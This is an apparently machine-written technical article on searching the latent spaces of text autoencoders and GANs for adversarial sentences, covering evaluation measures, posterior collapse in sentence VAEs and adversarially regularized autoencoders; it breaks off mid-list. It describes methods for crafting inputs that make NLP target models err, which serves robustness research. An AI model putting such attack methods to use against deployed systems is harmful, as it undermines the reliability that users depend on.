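# Adversarial search in the latent space of text autoencoders and generative adversarial networks

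## Adversarial sentences and continuous sentence spaces

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would treat it just like the original. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues reprint in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). An image classifier labelled the photograph correctly, but after an attacker added a pattern of noise too faint to see, the same classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

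Systems that process language have a similar weakness, in that a slight rewording of the input can change the output from right to wrong. The system under attack, here called the target model f, may be a sentiment classifier, a translation service or a chatbot. Newer models still have this weakness. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reviews recent findings that answers to a factual question can become inconsistent or worse when only the phrasing changes.

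Since 2017, some researchers have looked for such rewordings indirectly. They turn a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), pick nearby vectors, and turn each of these back into a sentence. The continuous space that contains the vectors is called a latent space.

### Why text is harder than images

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes the attacker's task for images as finding the x′ closest to x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier. Closeness is easy to measure with pixels because it is the size of the difference between two grids of numbers. The attacker can also search for x′ easily by following the classifier's gradient (the direction in which tiny changes to the pixels most raise its error).

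A sentence is a string of discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. As a result, there is no obvious distance between two sentences, and no gradient with respect to the words themselves. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out that readers notice even small edits and, worse, that replacing a single word can drastically alter what a text means.

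*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", to show how changing a sentence can go wrong. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" keeps the grammar but loses the compliment. Adding an "s" to "compare" breaks the grammar ("Shall I compares thee"). Changing the opening to "Am I gonna compare thee" preserves both meaning and grammar, but a reader may well suspect that someone has tampered with the line.

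An attacker who edits tokens has to avoid all of these at once. Alzantot and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm. They kept a population of variants, each with a few words swapped for near-synonyms that a language model rated as fitting the context, and recombined the most promising ones for up to 20 rounds, stopping if the target model gave the wrong label. But swapping words keeps the structure of the original sentence. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) argue that token substitution limits the variety of paraphrases, and that attacks which follow gradients often produce ungrammatical text. Encoding a sentence as a vector, moving the vector and decoding the result looked like a way around both problems. If a network has learned to produce good sentences, and similar sentences have nearby vectors, then a short move should produce a natural rewording, perhaps of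 the whole sentence at once.

### Encoders, decoders and generators

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder E maps a sentence x to a fixed-length vector, the code z = E(x), and the decoder D maps a code to a sentence. Training adjusts both networks so that the decoder gives high probability to the original sentence, which brings D(E(x)) close to x.

Most text decoders are autoregressive: they produce one token at a time. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the code and the tokens so far, and adds one token to the sentence. In symbols, with w₁, w₂ and so on for the tokens:

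P(x | z) = P(w₁ | z) × P(w₂ | w₁, z) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, z) × …

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, illustrate next-word prediction with the fragment "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue" or "clear" is a likely continuation and "refrigerator" is not. A text decoder makes the same kind of prediction with the code z as an extra input. The preceding words therefore pull each choice towards ordinary English, even when the code is unusual. They also make the output sensitive to small changes in z. In the simplest decoding scheme, which takes the most likely token at every step and never revises it, a slight change in z that alters one early word can change the rest of the sentence.

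A generative adversarial network (GAN) starts from noise instead of a sentence. Its generator G turns a noise vector s, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, into an artificial sample. A second network, the critic, learns to tell real samples from artificial ones, while the generator learns to produce samples that the critic can't distinguish from real ones. ("Adversarial" refers here to the contest between the two networks, not to attacks on f.) For text, the generator can output a code, z = G(s), which a decoder turns into a sentence. An attacker can then search either the continuous space of codes or the continuous space of noise vectors. To search among noise vectors, the attacker also needs an inverter network I, which maps the code of the original sentence back to the noise vector that would have produced it.

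### The search problem and the condition it leaves out

Over codes, the attacker's problem is:

z* = the z that minimises ‖z − E(x)‖, subject to f(D(z)) ≠ f(x)

The attacker looks for z*, the code nearest to the original sentence's code whose decoded sentence gets a different output from the target model. The decoded sentence, D(z*), is then the candidate adversarial sentence. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) carried out the first full attack of this kind in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, where they posed the same problem over noise vectors. This is a black-box attack because the attacker needs only the target model's outputs, not access to its internals.

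The formula has no term for the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, who work on images, write the correct answer as O(x), where O is a labelling oracle, in practice a group of people. In their notation the missing condition is:

O(D(z*)) = O(x)

Without it, the search can return a sentence for which the target model should change its output. Suppose x is "The film was wonderful" and D(z) is "The film was woeful". A classifier that switches from positive to negative is correct, but the switch still counts as a success under the formula.

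The formula also excludes a class of real errors, those in which the correct answer changes but the output of f stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues call inputs that cause these errors invariance adversarial examples. They took a classifier of handwritten digits that provably kept its original label for 87% of test images under any pixel change below a certain size. Then they made changes within that size that turned one digit into another for human viewers. On the examples they made by hand, the classifier agreed with people 12% of the time.

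Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume a small step keeps a sentence in its class. A better distance would make this assumption safer, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A distance is aligned if, for any input x, every input with the same correct answer is nearer to x than every input with a different one. Anyone with such a distance could label new inputs correctly by finding their nearest labelled neighbours. A latent distance that works most of the time is still possible, and is the best that can be expected for these attacks.

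### Reconstruction, fluency and meaning

Even before anyone asks about the correct answer, an attack through an autoencoder can fail in three separate ways.

Faithful reconstruction means that D(E(x)) returns x or something very near it. If it does not, the search may end at its starting point, z = E(x). The distance there is zero, so if the garbled copy already changes the output of f, it counts as the best possible solution under the formula. A reconstruction error in the autoencoder is then mistaken for a weakness of the target model.

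The codes around E(x) must also decode to fluent sentences. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) used a conventional autoencoder to decode points on a path between the codes of two ordinary sentences, one about going to the store for groceries and one about horses being a favourite animal. The sentences at both ends were good English, but points between them decoded to "horses are to buy any groceries" and "horses the favorite any animal".

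Adversarial sentences must also preserve the original meaning, and a fluent sentence can still depart far from it. The system of Zhao and colleagues turned "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" into two grammatical sentences, "A man is playing an acoustic guitar" and "A man is playing with an elephant".

Researchers want attacks to preserve meaning mainly so that the correct answer stays the same. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2019 survey, notes that an adversarial example loses its purpose if the "should-be" output changes along with the model's output. An attack sentence is valid if it is grammatical and leaves the correct answer unchanged, but keeping the meaning does not always preserve the correct answer. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with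 "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Conversely, a review can apparently keep its sentiment while losing much of its meaning. When Alzantot and colleagues showed volunteers their altered film reviews, 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. Morris and colleagues later asked judges whether the changes made by the same attack preserved meaning, and the average rating was 2.70 on a five-point scale where 4 meant "agree".

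### Common measures

Human judgement is slow and costly, so most experiments also rely on automatic measures:

- Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the token's probability; a value of 20 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had 20 equally likely tokens to choose from. Its usual purpose is to rate language models, since, as *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* explains, a good one gives high probability to real sentences it has never seen, but attack researchers hold the model fixed and read low perplexity as a sign of fluency.
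- BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in one text also occur in a reference text, with a penalty for texts that are too short. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, devised it for machine translation, and it serves equally well to compare a decoded sentence with the original.
- Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Counted in words, the "winter's day" version is one edit away from Shakespeare's line and the "Am I gonna" version is two, so the change of sense comes out as the smaller change.
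- Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and equals 1 when they point the same way. Applied to sentence vectors, often from an encoder other than the attacker's own E, it is a common proxy for closeness in meaning.
- Attack success rate is the percentage of inputs for which an attack finds a successful adversarial example. Where the output is not a class label, success means a drop in quality beyond some threshold, as Zinkovich and colleagues note.

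An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as success. Morris and colleagues kept the search procedure of one synonym-swapping attack but tightened its checks on meaning and grammar, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

### The SNLI entailment task

Several latent-space experiments use the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). It contains 570,152 pairs of English sentences, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true.

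Most of the premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis for each label. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." This caption entails "There are animals outdoors", is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

Attacks on textual entailment models typically change only the hypothesis. In one word-swap attack by Alzantot and colleagues, the premise is that a runner in purple strives for the finish line, and the hypothesis is that a runner wants to head for it. The target model predicted entailment with 86% confidence. When "racer" replaced "runner" in the hypothesis, the model predicted contradiction with 43% confidence.

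Hypotheses average only 8.3 tokens, so changing one word can alter much of the meaning. The correct label is also not always certain. About a tenth of the pairs received labels from four more annotators, and individual labels matched the majority label 89% of the time. Human checks on attack sentences would therefore show some disagreement even if the attack had changed nothing.

### A ball of codes as a small change in wording

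The set of sentences D(z) with ‖z − E(x)‖ ≤ ε would define "a small change in wording" exactly, with only ε to set. Attackers could search this set, and defenders could train or verify models against it. This depends on latent distance following meaning, so that harmless rewordings fall inside the set and changes of meaning fall outside it.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, built such sets for images. They trained a generator on pairs of original and altered images to reproduce the alterations, and defined the allowed changes as everything the generator outputs from a ball of latent vectors. They warned that a learned set is less rigorous than one defined by a formula, so they measured how closely it can approximate real alterations absent from the training data.

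Sentences pose an extra difficulty because usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a region around a sentence vector correspond to valid sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) observe this in *NLP Verification*, where they study proofs that a classifier gives every point in such a region the same label. They call the mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap. A decoder maps every point in the region to some string of tokens, but the string may not be a sentence, let alone a paraphrase.

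*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) checks a single sentence against two explicit lists of edits, one that keeps its meaning and one that changes it. The check subtracts the largest squared distance that any meaning-preserving edit moves the sentence's vector from the smallest squared distance for any meaning-changing edit. Only a positive result certifies that the encoder separates the two lists around that sentence. For Shakespeare's line, the encoder would have to place "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" nearer to the original than the version with winter in it. Researchers began to test in 2019 whether sentence autoencoders arrange sentences by meaning in this way.

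## Sentence variational autoencoders and posterior collapse, 2015 onward

A conventional autoencoder learns one code for each training sentence, but its training doesn't control what lies between the codes. This is why the path from a sentence about buying groceries to one about favourite animals ran through broken English. Bowman and colleagues used this failure in 2015 to motivate the variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder of a VAE maps a sentence to a small cloud of codes instead of a single point, and a penalty during training packs the clouds together around the origin. The decoder then has to produce plausible sentences from anywhere in the packed region.

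Training a VAE on text often yields a decoder that produces good English while making little or no use of the latent code. This defect undermines adversarial search in the latent space, which otherwise looks well suited to an attacker's needs.

### The model and its paths between sentences

Both networks in the 2015 model were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one word at a time while updating an internal memory. For a sentence x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the code. These define a Gaussian distribution q(z | x). During training, the model samples the code z from this distribution, so the decoder must learn to reconstruct the sentence from codes around μ as well as from μ itself. An attack starts from a single code E(x), and μ is the natural choice.

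Bowman and colleagues trained the model on about 80 million sentences from 12,000 e-books, mostly fiction, and then decoded points on straight lines between random codes. One line went from "i want to talk to you" through "i want to be with you" and "i don't want to be with you" to "she didn't want to be with him". The decoded sentences were all grammatical, and neighbouring ones usually shared a topic and a sentence structure.

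The VAE also filled in missing sentence endings more convincingly than an ordinary language model. A simple classifier that looked only at which words occurred beat chance by 28.3 percentage points when telling the language model's endings from real ones, but by only 22.4 points for the VAE's. Bowman and colleagues hoped that later models would separate style from content within the code. This would help an attacker, who wants to change how a sentence is phrased without changing its content.

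On the same paths, "I want to be with you" and "I don't want to be with you" were neighbours, although they mean opposite things. Bowman and colleagues also noticed that sentences with similar syntax and topic but opposite sentiment could have similar codes, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile". A short step between two such codes changes the correct label for a sentiment classifier.

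### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximise log P(x), the log-probability that the model as a whole gives to each training sentence. Computing this would mean averaging over every possible code, which is infeasible, so VAEs maximise a quantity that is never larger, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = average over z from q(z | x) of log P(x | z) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log P(x)

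The average of log P(x | z) measures reconstruction, meaning how much probability the decoder assigns to the original sentence given a code drawn from that sentence's cloud. Its negative is the reconstruction loss, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A word to which the decoder gives probability ½ adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the loss, and a word it predicts with certainty adds nothing.

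KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the sentence's cloud with the prior p(z), a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. For each dimension of the code it comes to

½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The KL term is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1, which means the encoder outputs the prior and its output contains no information about the sentence. Without the KL term, σ would shrink towards zero and the model would become a conventional autoencoder.

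The KL term, averaged over all sentences, is the sum of two parts. One is the mutual information between codes and sentences, which measures how much a code reveals about its sentence. The other is the mismatch between the prior and the average of the encoder's code distributions across all sentences. Neither part can be negative, so the average KL term is always at least as large as the mutual information. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) use these two parts to diagnose trained models in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*.

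### How training arrives at an empty code

At the start of training, the untrained encoder produces codes that are close to noise. The decoder can still reduce its loss quickly by learning which words tend to follow which, as any language model does. Meanwhile, the KL term penalises every departure of μ from 0 and of σ from 1, and these departures don't improve reconstruction while the decoder ignores the codes. The encoder's output distribution therefore moves to the prior. In the resulting stable state, called posterior collapse, the code is pure noise, the decoder does best by ignoring it, and almost no training signal passes from the decoder back to the encoder.

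Bowman and colleagues found that straightforward training led to posterior collapse in all but "vanishingly rare cases". They thought the LSTM decoder made the problem worse because it is sensitive to small variations in its internal state, such as those introduced by randomly sampling z.

Suppose, for example, that half of the training sentences are in the past tense and half in the present, and that the encoder marks the tense in one dimension of the code, with μ = 1 for past, μ = −1 for present and σ = 0.5. The KL term for this dimension is ½ (1 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1), or 0.82 nats per sentence. Without the code, the decoder has to predict the tense at the first verb with no information, which adds 0.69 nats to the reconstruction loss. With the code, it predicts the tense correctly nearly every time, and this average loss falls to about 0.06 nats. The code therefore lowers the reconstruction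 loss by 0.63 nats but adds 0.82 nats to the KL term, so training will remove the tense from the code.

Later verbs don't make encoding the tense more useful, because an autoregressive decoder can infer the tense from the words it has already produced. A decoder without access to those words would have to predict the tense separately at every verb. In a sentence with two verbs, the code would then reduce the reconstruction loss by about 1.27 nats while still adding 0.82 nats to the KL term, so the model would keep encoding the tense.

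*Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) uses data compression to give a general rule for when a VAE will use its latent code, z. A VAE in effect transmits a sentence in two parts, first the code and then whatever information the code leaves out. The paper concludes that the model will use z only when this two-part message is efficient. A decoder that could model English perfectly from the preceding words would not use z.

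Bowman and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2015 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. An ordinary language model had a loss of 100 nats per sentence. The VAE, trained with two countermeasures against collapse, had a loss of 101, with 99 from reconstruction and 2 from KL. When they hid all the preceding words from both decoders, the language model's loss rose to 135 nats and the VAE's to 125, with 110 from reconstruction and 15 from KL. The code therefore reduced reconstruction loss by 25 nats while adding 15 in KL. The comparison is slightly unfair to the VAE, because its totals are upper limits on its true loss.

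### Remedies that change the penalty

KL annealing, one of the two countermeasures, multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so that the encoder can store information in the code early on with little or no penalty. In the 2015 experiments, the KL term rose sharply at first, dropped steeply once the full penalty applied, and then slowly rose again as the model learned to encode information more compactly.

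However, annealing ends with the original objective, which again encourages posterior collapse. When He and colleagues trained annealed VAEs on longer texts, using questions and answers from Yahoo and reviews from Yelp, the KL term ended at 0.0 nats on both datasets in all five runs.

Another option is to keep the KL weight below 1 permanently. In He and colleagues' experiments on Yahoo data, the effect was abrupt. The KL divergence was 0.0 nats at a weight of 0.8, 0.3 at 0.6, 6.3 at 0.4 and 19.1 at 0.2. They estimated that only 3.3 of the 19.1 nats were information about the text and that the rest was mismatch between the codes and the prior. The model's fit to new text also got worse. A high KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that the code is informative.

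*Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, a paper on image models, introduced a remedy called free bits. It splits the code into groups of dimensions and replaces the KL cost of each group j with

max(λ, KL of group j)

The penalty is constant below the threshold of λ nats, so the encoder cannot reduce it further by removing information. *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016) reports better likelihoods on small photographs for thresholds between 0.125 and 2 nats. The method has since become common for text, where the results are less clear.

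### Remedies that weaken the decoder

The other 2015 countermeasure was word dropout, which replaces a random share of the preceding words with an "unknown" marker during training. The decoder can then infer less from context and has to rely more on z. To see what z contributed, Bowman and colleagues drew random values of z and always took the decoder's most likely next word. With no dropout, the samples they print are "'no,' he said" and "'thank you,' he said". When the model kept 75% of the words, the sentences became longer and more varied. When it kept none, z carried the most information, but the output was no longer English ("i i hear some of of of").

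Yang, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Variational Autoencoders for Text Modeling using Dilated Convolutions*, limited how many earlier words the decoder could use, instead of hiding words at random. They used a convolutional network, which computes each word from a fixed window of earlier ones. On Yahoo texts, which average 78 words, the KL term was 13.3 nats with a window of 15 words, 11.8 with 63, 6.7 with 125 and 0.7 with 187. With an LSTM decoder, which can use all the earlier words, it ended at 0.0.

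The version with a 125-word window and a pretrained encoder needed 332.1 nats per text, against 334.9 for an LSTM language model. According to Yang and colleagues, this was the first time a VAE had beaten a plain language model at modelling text. Most of the decoders with wider windows also had more layers, so window size may not fully explain the results. Still, the pattern fits the tense example, in that the code is more useful when the decoder can work out less from context.

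### The lagging encoder

He et al. argue that posterior collapse is partly a matter of timing during training. They compare the encoder's distribution q(z | x) with the posterior implied by the current decoder, which gives the probability of each code z given x. The ELBO equals log P(x) minus the KL divergence between these two distributions, so training pulls them together.

To watch this happen, they trained a VAE with a one-dimensional code on artificial sequences. For 500 of the sequences, they tracked the mean of the encoder's distribution over codes and the mean of the distribution implied by the decoder. All the means started at zero. The decoder's implied means then spread out, which meant the decoder had started to connect different codes with different sequences, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. The training pressure to match the two distributions moved the decoder's means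 back toward zero, and the model collapsed.

The fix is therefore to update the encoder repeatedly, typically 30 to 100 times, before each decoder update. Normal training resumes once the information in the code stops growing, usually within five epochs (passes through the data). On Yahoo text, this gave a KL term of 5.6 nats, of which 3.0 were information, without changing the standard objective. Training took about twice as long as for a basic VAE on Yahoo and nearly four times as long on Yelp. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) criticises the added training time and instead proposes normalising the encoder's output over each batch of training examples.

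However, three nats can distinguish only about 20 equally likely alternatives, whereas each Yahoo text takes around 328 nats to encode. A model can therefore avoid collapse by the usual metrics and still retain almost none of the wording.

### How much of the sentence comes back

The practical test for an attack is whether decoding E(x) returns x. In *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text*, Li, He and colleagues (2019) compared the main remedies with 32-dimensional codes. They also tried their own combination, which first trains the encoder as part of a conventional autoencoder and then continues with free bits and annealing. BLEU here runs from 0 to 100, with 100 for a perfect copy.

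| Training method | Reconstruction cost, Penn Treebank (nats) | KL cost, Penn Treebank (nats) | Reconstruction BLEU, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional autoencoder | 70.36 | none | 60.80 |
| Standard VAE | 101.27 | 0.00 | 1.82 |
| KL annealing | 101.28 | 0.00 | 2.51 |
| Cyclic annealing (the weight rises several times) | 101.85 | 1.37 | 4.39 |
| Extra encoder updates | 100.26 | 0.93 | 2.95 |
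| Free bits, one threshold of 7 nats for the whole code | 95.63 | 7.05 | 8.07 |
| Pretrained encoder and free bits, target of 4 nats | 96.91 | 4.99 | 8.62 |

Compared with the standard VAE, free bits with a single threshold lowered reconstruction loss by 5.6 nats but raised KL by 7.05. This is worse by the standard objective, so training without the threshold would reverse it. When Li and colleagues pretrained an encoder and then switched to the plain ELBO, the model collapsed immediately. This suggests that timing alone doesn't explain collapse, since the encoder was already trained.

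Their results also expose a weakness in another popular metric, the number of active units. A dimension counts as active if the variance of its mean across sentences is above 0.01. On the Penn Treebank, free bits with a separate threshold for each dimension made all 32 dimensions active but reduced reconstruction loss by only 2.3 nats. The single threshold left 4 dimensions active and reduced the loss by more than twice as much.

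Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, found much the same on Yelp sentences of fewer than 16 words. A standard VAE collapsed completely and reconstructed with a BLEU score close to 0. Word dropout did poorly at every setting, with a best score of 12.8 at a dropout rate of 0.7, and they left it out of their remaining comparisons. Lowering the KL weight did bring the wording back, but sentences decoded from random codes became less fluent as it did so. (The main subject of their paper is a different autoencoder, which learns to repair damaged sentences.)

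A code may still be useful when its BLEU score is low, since a good paraphrase can score badly too. Li and colleagues checked this indirectly by training a simple classifier to label Yelp reviews using only the reviews' codes. With 10,000 labelled examples, it reached 64.0% on codes from a standard VAE, 83.8% on those from a conventional autoencoder and 89.5% on those from their own method. The codes from their method therefore predicted the label well, even though a similarly trained model reproduced very little of the wording of SNLI sentences.

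### Collapse in recent text models

Language VAEs now commonly use pretrained Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) as encoder and decoder, and most keep the Gaussian prior, according to *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026). A pretrained decoder can already produce fluent English before it receives a code, which if anything should make it more likely to generate text without using the code.

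Designers still add loss terms to prevent posterior collapse. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) trains its text VAE with an additional masking loss, to keep the encoder from losing the meaning while the decoder only memorises surface text. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder built on Google's Gemma model. It reproduced 53.6% of texts exactly without a KL penalty, but only 29.8% when the penalty was applied to the raw codes. Adding a further coding stage and applying the penalty there instead raised the share to 70.6%. This model has far more capacity than the 2015 one, since it represents a text with 256 vectors instead of one.

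Removing the penalty also causes problems. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes an autoencoder for short chunks of text that reconstructed almost perfectly without regularisation, but a minor change to z could make the decoder output completely unrelated tokens. Adding a KL term and random dropout during training made it robust, and it then reconstructed more than 99.9% of tokens correctly despite substantial noise in z. Whole sentences are harder than short chunks because a single vector has to hold many more words.

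*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation Reveal About a Neural Network?* (2026) has probably the most direct test for collapse. The test keeps the preceding words fixed, replaces the latent code with one from a different sentence, and measures how much the predicted word probabilities change. In a VAE trained on the Penn Treebank with a strong KL penalty, the probabilities barely changed. Reconstruction loss still fell during training at every penalty setting, so a falling loss does not show that the decoder is using the code.

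### Newer theory, mostly from images

Recent theoretical work explains more precisely when and why collapse happens, but hardly any of it deals with text. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a threshold for decoders that output numbers with Gaussian noise of a fixed variance. The model collapses when this variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. Above this threshold, the decoder's noise already accounts for more variation than the data contain in any direction, which leaves none for the code to explain.

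They compare this to a phase transition, like water freezing, because the KL cost falls to exactly zero at the threshold and stays there. In their test on synthetic data, the KL cost vanished at the predicted threshold of 1. Earlier derivations applied only to linear models, but this one allows deep networks, and the tests include two image datasets. The derivation does not carry over directly to text, because a text decoder outputs word probabilities and has no noise variance to compare. The KL cost on Yahoo text drops suddenly between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which looks similar, but four settings are too few to establish a transition.

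In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) traces collapse to two causes. As σ approaches 1, the training signal from reconstruction can fade faster than the signal from the KL term. Sampling z also destroys part of what the encoder computed, so the decoder loses little when the rest disappears too. The proposed remedy, variance equalization, samples the code with noise σ^λ instead of σ, with λ above 1, but still computes the KL term from σ. In the tense example, λ = 2 would reduce the noise from 0.5 to 0.25 while the KL term stayed at 0.82 nats instead of rising to 1.42.

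The method reduced the number of collapsed dimensions from 16 to 1 on binary images of handwritten digits. All the experiments use images, but one has an autoregressive decoder, which makes it the closest to the text case. It shows that likelihood, too, can be a poor measure of whether a decoder uses its code, since two models with nearly the same likelihood (3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension) differed by a factor of 6.2 in how much of the decoder's capacity went to the code.

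Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, compared the active-units rule with an entropy-based criterion across 180 trained models and found that the two disagreed on fewer than 1% of dimensions. But both measure only how much a dimension varies. After rescaling the collapsed dimensions, Clapham and colleagues could still recover class labels and other properties of the input from them. This shows that a separate analysis can extract such information from a code, but not that a text decoder would use it or that the wording of a sentence could be recovered in the same way.

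A model may also collapse for some inputs but not others. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) proposes a definition of collapse whose threshold depends on the input, and a training term that penalises the gap between z and E(D(z)). On small images of clothing, with a KL weight of 0.1, the training term raised the share of active dimensions from 22% to 95%. The paper tests it only on images. Applying it to text would not be straightforward, because D(z) would be a string of discrete words, which gradients do not pass through.

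### What a collapsed model does to an attack

In a VAE that has collapsed completely, the decoder's word probabilities no longer depend on z. If the decoder always takes the most likely word, every code gives the same sentence, perhaps "'no,' he said". If an attacker searches around E(x) and the target model labels that sentence differently from x, the search records a success at a distance of zero.

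If the decoder samples each word from its predicted probabilities, each attempt gives a new sentence unrelated to the original. Against a sentiment classifier that labels half of such sentences positive and half negative, ten attempts would change the label at least once 99.9% of the time. The attack would appear to succeed almost every time, with fluent sentences and tiny latent distances, even if the classifier never made a mistake.

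Partial collapse is harder to notice because the output still somewhat resembles the input. Bowman and colleagues encoded "we looked out at the setting sun" and decoded the mean of its posterior distribution, without moving the code. The result was "they were laughing at the same time", which has the same number of words and a somewhat similar structure. One random draw from the same distribution gave "i looked up at the blue sky", which is closer in meaning, and another gave "it was down on the dance floor". The codes seemed to capture sentence length, parts of speech and topic, and reconstruction got worse as sentences got longer.

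A perplexity check would not catch this, because the decoder is a language model and writes fluent text whatever the code contains. The best model of Li and colleagues, which had a reconstruction BLEU of 8.62, produced a smooth path from "a man with a cane is walking down the street" to "people are outside in a city", and every sentence on it would pass as a photo caption. If an SNLI attack replaced the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" with one of these sentences, an entailment model would be right to stop predicting entailment from the premise about two dogs in the field.

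Before starting a search, an attacker can detect posterior collapse by decoding the unmodified code E(x) and comparing the result with x, and by checking whether the output changes when E(x) is replaced with another sentence's code. If collapse varies between inputs, averages over a test set are not enough, so it is worth comparing the decoded result with x for each sentence under attack.

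## Adversarially regularized autoencoders, 2017–2018

The KL term in a VAE penalises both the information in the codes and their mismatch with the prior, but only the mismatch makes it hard to generate good sentences. In *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a model (ARAE) that penalises only the mismatch. It gives each sentence a single code, as a conventional autoencoder does, and uses a GAN to control the overall distribution of codes. When they trained a VAE like that of Bowman and colleagues for comparison, it did not use its code.

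ARAE matters here because Zhao, Dua and Singh used it for their attacks on text systems.

### A GAN that never handles words

ARAE also avoids a problem with GANs for text. A GAN's generator learns from the critic's gradient, which measures how much the critic's score would change with a tiny change in each output number. When the output is a sentence, a tiny change in the word probabilities almost always leaves the most likely word the same, so the gradient is zero and the generator can't learn from it.

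One workaround is reinforcement learning, which treats the critic's score as a reward. According to Zhao, Kim and colleagues, it often requires also training the generator as an ordinary language model. Another workaround is to give the critic the generator's word probabilities instead of its words. *Latent Code and Text-based Generative Adversarial Networks for Soft-text Generation* (Haidar, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the weakness of this approach with a two-word language. A real word is always (1, 0) or (0, 1), while the generator's output usually lies on the line between these points, so the critic can tell them apart without learning anything about language.

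In ARAE, the generator turns a noise vector s into a code G(s), and the critic compares it with the codes of real sentences. Both kinds of code are continuous vectors, so gradients can pass through them. Words appear only at the encoder's input and the decoder's output.

### The Wasserstein distance

The critic in the original GAN classifies samples as real or artificial, which amounts to measuring how little the two distributions overlap. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses a simple example to show why this can fail. Suppose the real data are spread evenly along a vertical line, and the generated data along a parallel line at a distance θ. The lines overlap only when θ = 0, so the usual measure of overlap has the same value at every other distance and gives the generator no indication of which way to move.

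The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth-mover distance, is the least work needed to reshape one distribution, pictured as a heap of earth, into another. Work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. For the two lines, the Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as they approach each other.

Finding the cheapest way to move the earth is usually infeasible, but an equivalent definition uses a critic C that gives each point a score:

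W = the largest possible value of (average C over real samples − average C over generated samples)

The critic's score may change by at most 1 per unit of distance, because without this limit the difference could be arbitrarily large. In the example, a critic that scores each point by its horizontal position, with the right sign, gives a difference of exactly |θ|.

Arjovsky and colleagues enforced this limit roughly, by clipping every weight in the critic to a small range, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to do it. A wide range slows the critic's training, and a narrow one can make its gradients vanish. *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) explains that a later version instead penalises the size of the critic's gradient at points between real and generated samples. ARAE used clipping, though other researchers told Zhao,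 Kim and colleagues that the penalty worked slightly better.

### The three training steps

For short SNLI sentences, the noise vector has 100 dimensions and the code 300. The encoder and decoder are LSTMs, and the encoder's output is scaled to length 1, so every sentence lies on the surface of a sphere. Each round of training has three steps:

1. **Reconstruction.** The encoder and decoder minimise the average of −log P(x | E(x)), the usual autoencoder loss.
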